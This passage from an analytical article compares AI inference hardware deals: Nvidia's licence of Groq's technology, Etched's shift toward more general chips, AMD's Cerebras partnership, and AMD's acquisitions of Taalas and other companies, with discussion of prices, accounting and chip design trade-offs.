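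| Etched | HBM and SRAM, shared among chips | The whole model, including its type | Still independent | First customer rack installed in July |
| Taalas HC1 | Mask ROM | Adapters and context length | AMD bought the company | Public demonstration, no AMD product announced |

### Nvidia's licence from Groq

Groq announced on 24 December 2025 that Nvidia had licensed its inference technology. Founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other employees moved to Nvidia. Groq remained an independent company under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and kept its cloud service running. *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq*, from Bloomberg (2025), reported that Nvidia would build Groq's chip design into future products. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can offer the same technology to other companies, though it has lost many of the people who know it best.

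News reports put the price at $20 billion, but Nvidia's annual report gives a lower figure. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year. The $3 billion difference may be pay for the employees who moved, which Nvidia would record as wages over time, or the early reports may have been wrong.

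Nvidia's $17 billion Groq deal cost about six times the most that AMD could pay for Taalas. The two deals are much closer relative to the buyers' revenue. The Groq price was about 25 percent of Nvidia's $68.1 billion revenue in the quarter that included the deal, and the maximum Taalas price is 22 percent of AMD's third-quarter revenue. But AMD made nearly half of its price conditional, while Nvidia seems only to have postponed payment of about a quarter of its price.

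According to Futurum, the deals differ sharply because Nvidia licensed an architecture, while AMD bought a fast design process and the people who run it. Nvidia's accounts make the difference look smaller. Nvidia valued Groq's technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, which includes the value of a skilled team, so it may have paid more for Groq's people than for Groq's existing designs.

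In March 2026, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote in *Letter from Senators Warren, Blumenthal to NVIDIA on Groq Deal* that the deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". American companies must notify regulators before large purchases of shares or assets, but a non-exclusive licence usually falls outside that rule. The goodwill in Nvidia's accounts gives the senators some support, because accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it acquires a business. But competition law uses different tests, so this doesn't show that Nvidia broke any rule. AMD bought Taalas outright and had to wait for regulatory approval.

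Nvidia got a product quickly from its Groq licence. It showed the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of Groq-based chips, in March 2026 and promised it for the second half of the year, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026). The rack had entered full production by 24 August, eight months after the licence, according to Wheatley's *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (2026). Groq must have done much of the design work before the deal, since a new chip normally takes years. Taalas was at an earlier stage when AMD bought it, with one test chip and no public sign of the next.

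NVIDIA lists 500 MB of SRAM and 150 terabytes a second of bandwidth for each chip, about twice the figures for Groq's original chip. A rack of 256 chips has 128 GB of SRAM. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 GB, so it would need 1,000 of these chips in four racks, compared with 50 of Taalas's planned HC2 chips. But the operator can load a different trillion-weight model onto the NVIDIA chips whenever a better one appears.

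NVIDIA claims that adding LPX racks to its Vera Rubin GPU systems brings in ten times as much revenue per watt. This projection assumes customers will pay higher prices for faster tokens. The business case for Taalas depends on the same assumption, as the break-even example illustrates.

### Etched and the retreat from specialisation

Etched is the closest precedent for a company that gave up flexibility to gain speed. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* that Etched launched in 2021 to design chips for specific AI models and later switched to chips that support a variety of designs. In 2024 it was promoting Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers, the type of model behind nearly all large language models. Sohu was still far less restricted than HC1, because its owner could have loaded the weights of any transformer that fit.

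Etched is now delivering hardware that already runs large mixture-of-experts models and some models that aren't transformers, according to StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation*.

Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes two main techniques. The first is to run the arithmetic circuits at less than half the voltage of most AI chips. A digital circuit's switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy to about a quarter. The chip can then do more arithmetic before it overheats, which helps most with prefill and large batches. But transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so the chip needs more of them working in parallel.

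The second technique speeds up decode. Etched links many chips so that they share one pool of HBM and SRAM. The chips can read different parts of the weights at the same time, but they must exchange results many times per token. Deutscher, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that some communications take 700 milliseconds over Etched's links and 4,000 on rival chips. The unit is almost certainly nanoseconds, because an H200 writes a whole token of Llama 3.1 8B in about 4 milliseconds. If a model needed 100 such exchanges per token, they would take 70 microseconds instead of 400, which alone would limit one user to about 14,000 tokens a second instead of 2,500.

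Etched says early customer tests show record speed and efficiency, but its June announcement gives no figures in tokens per second. The trading firm Jane Street installed the first rack in July 2026, and Etched reports more than $1 billion in contracts. Jane Street also led the August funding round, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than one from a customer with no stake in the company.

That round valued Etched at $21 billion, seven times the most AMD could pay for Taalas. The contracts explain part of the gap. Etched is also much larger, with more than 400 engineers and at least $1.8 billion raised in its recent rounds, while Taalas had about 25 people and $219 million in funding. Etched's decision to make its chips more general counts somewhat against hardwiring, because the company had strong reason to defend specialised chips. Its reasons may not apply to Taalas, though. A chip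 that runs only transformers, unlike a hardwired one, still has to fetch its weights from memory, so it gives up flexibility without removing the main cause of slow decode.

### AMD's partnership with Cerebras

AMD and Cerebras announced their partnership on 23 July 2026. AMD's Helios racks will do prefill, and Cerebras's wafer-sized chips will do decode. TechRadar's *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* contrasted the partnership with Nvidia's payment for the same kind of technology. Two weeks later, AMD agreed to buy Taalas, which would give it a decode technology of its own.

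AMD did not announce any payment to Cerebras. Cerebras plans to install Helios racks in its own data centres and offer the combined service first through its cloud, so AMD gains a customer for its GPUs. Cerebras keeps its technology and remains free to work with AMD's rivals.

AMD (2026) expects the combination to produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as Cerebras hardware alone. This doesn't show that the combined system is more efficient than GPUs. The two companies estimated the figure in July by modeling the system's performance with Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, and not by testing it.

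A fivefold gain is possible if Cerebras's chips would otherwise spend most of their time processing prompts. If they would spend 80 percent of it on prefill and 20 percent on decode, moving prefill to Helios would let them decode all the time and produce five times as many tokens. Helios uses power too, so a fivefold gain per watt would require a prefill share above 80 percent. A coding agent that reads long files and writes short changes could reach that share. Helios may also store some of the data for long texts, which would free SRAM on Cerebras's chips for more users.

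### Why AMD might want both

The speed figures suggest that Taalas suits the low-latency market better than Cerebras, at least for small models. Taalas's HC1 generates text for one user about nine times as fast as Cerebras does with the same small model, but its total output may be no higher than a busy GPU's. These figures don't support Futurum's division of the market, which assigns Cerebras to customers who need the lowest latency and Taalas to high-volume decode with a model that doesn't change.

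It makes more sense to divide the work by how often the model changes. A Cerebras system can switch to a new release as soon as engineers have adapted the software, which suits an AI laboratory that updates its models every few months. A Taalas chip suits a model that will stay popular long enough to repay the cost of the masks and cards. AMD could even offer the two in sequence, with a customer serving a new model on Cerebras hardware first, then ordering hardwired chips if people were willing to pay for the speed.

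Timing is another reason for AMD to have both. Cerebras already sells systems that can run very large models, while Taalas has only simulated one. If HC2 is late or fails, AMD can still offer customers fast decode through Cerebras. If HC2 works, AMD will own the technology and won't have to depend on Cerebras, a separate listed company, for fast decode.

In that case, Cerebras's wafers and Taalas's chips would compete directly for the same job in systems where Instinct GPUs read the prompts. Both would be aimed at coding agents, voice assistants and other services whose users will pay for speed. HC2 should hold far more weights per unit area of silicon than a Cerebras wafer. If that density lets Taalas charge less, it could take the customers whose models change least, while Cerebras would keep those who update often or need the original 16-bit weights.

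AMD would sell GPUs whether customers chose Taalas or Cerebras chips, so it can let the two compete. Cerebras has more to lose, because its partner AMD now owns a possible replacement for its chips. But Cerebras doesn't depend on AMD to reach the market, since its large customers include OpenAI and Amazon Web Services.

### AMD's other AI purchases

Taalas was one of several AI companies and teams that AMD took over between 2024 and 2026. The table gives the announced prices where known, including any conditional payments.

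| Company or team | Date | Price | What AMD gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo AI | 2024 | $665 million | A Finnish laboratory that builds AI models |
| ZT Systems | Agreed 2024, completed 2025 | $4.9 billion | Engineers who design servers and racks |
| MK1 | November 2025 | | Inference software |
| Mext | June 2026 | | Technology for using memory more efficiently |
| FastFlowLM team | July 2026 | | Developers of software that runs language models on AMD's laptop processors |
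| Taalas | November 2026 | About $2.9 billion | Hardwired chips and the people who design them |
| World Labs | November 2026 | $8.2 billion | A research team that builds models of 3D environments |

The four known prices of AMD's deals add up to about $16.7 billion, slightly less than Nvidia recorded for Groq. ZT Systems and World Labs account for nearly four-fifths of that sum, and neither makes inference chips, so AMD has not concentrated its spending on inference hardware as Nvidia did with Groq. Kwon gives the price of Silo AI, and SiliconANGLE lists the deals for MK1, Mext and the FastFlowLM team.

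Most of the earlier deals were meant to make AMD's programmable chips easier to buy and use. Nvidia has long sold complete systems with mature software, and AMD needed both to compete. ZT's engineers gave AMD the skills to design whole racks such as Helios. Silo AI's researchers know what developers need when they train and run models on AMD hardware. MK1 helps AMD's existing chips run models efficiently in data centres, and FastFlowLM does the same for laptops. Mext's work on memory is useful when HBM is scarce and expensive. These five deals form a fairly coherent strategy, though it covers much more than inference.

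Taalas fits the complete-systems part of that strategy because its cards will need servers, networking and GPUs around them. But its chips will sell only if customers accept a fixed model, while AMD's earlier purchases make programmable chips more attractive. Every improvement MK1's engineers make to inference on GPUs reduces the advantage over GPUs that a hardwired chip needs to justify its cost. AMD doesn't know how many customers will want fixed models, so it can reasonably pay for both approaches, but Taalas is a separate bet within the wider plan.

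World Labs' work is further from inference chips. The company develops models that create interactive 3D environments and technology for training robots in simulation. Evertiq reports that the World Labs team will continue this research and also work with AMD's engineers, so that what they learn about new models can influence future hardware. Su said that AMD has to "optimize compute platforms and models together".

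Taalas takes that idea further by building the model into the chip itself. AMD could one day do this with a World Labs model, which would avoid the problem of getting weights from another company. Speed would also be valuable, because an interactive 3D world has to respond immediately to the user. However, AMD has not proposed such a chip, and a research team that is still changing its models would be a poor first customer because the chip couldn't be updated to match.
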